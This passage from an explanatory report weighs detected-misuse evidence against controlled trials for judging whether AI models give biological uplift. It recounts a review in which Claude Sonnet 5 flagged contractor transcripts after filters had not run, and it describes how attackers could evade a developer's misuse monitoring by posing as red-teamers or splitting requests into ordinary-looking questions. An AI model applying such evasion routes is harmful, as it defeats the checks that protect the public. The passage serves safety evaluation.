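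Evidence from detected misuse avoids the problem of finding realistic volunteers, because real attackers choose their own goals and try as hard as they can. It can also show whether attackers work alone, combine several models or bring in expert help. But it has no control arm, and a developer who sees someone ask for dangerous help may still not know whether the answers were useful, whether the person could have found them elsewhere or whether they ever entered a laboratory.

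A lack of detected misuse is hard to interpret, as a review by Anthropic shows. After discovering that its biological filters had not run on its contractors' conversations, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 search those conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, The Next Web reports.

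Even if none of 30 randomly chosen transcripts shows misuse, up to about a tenth of the roughly 380 red-teaming transcripts could. An attacker would also be hardest to spot in red teaming, because everyone doing it asks for dangerous information. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, a threat actor could probably have gotten a red-teaming job at one of its vendors.

Experts would be even harder to detect, because they can divide a project into questions that look like ordinary research and they need less explicit help. Someone who has stolen a model or downloaded an open-weight one leaves no conversations for the developer to search. A lack of detected misuse is therefore poor evidence that a model can't help experts, but the cases that are detected can make trials more realistic. If investigators find attackers using better tools or working in larger teams than trial participants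 do, organisers can give the next treatment arm the same advantages.
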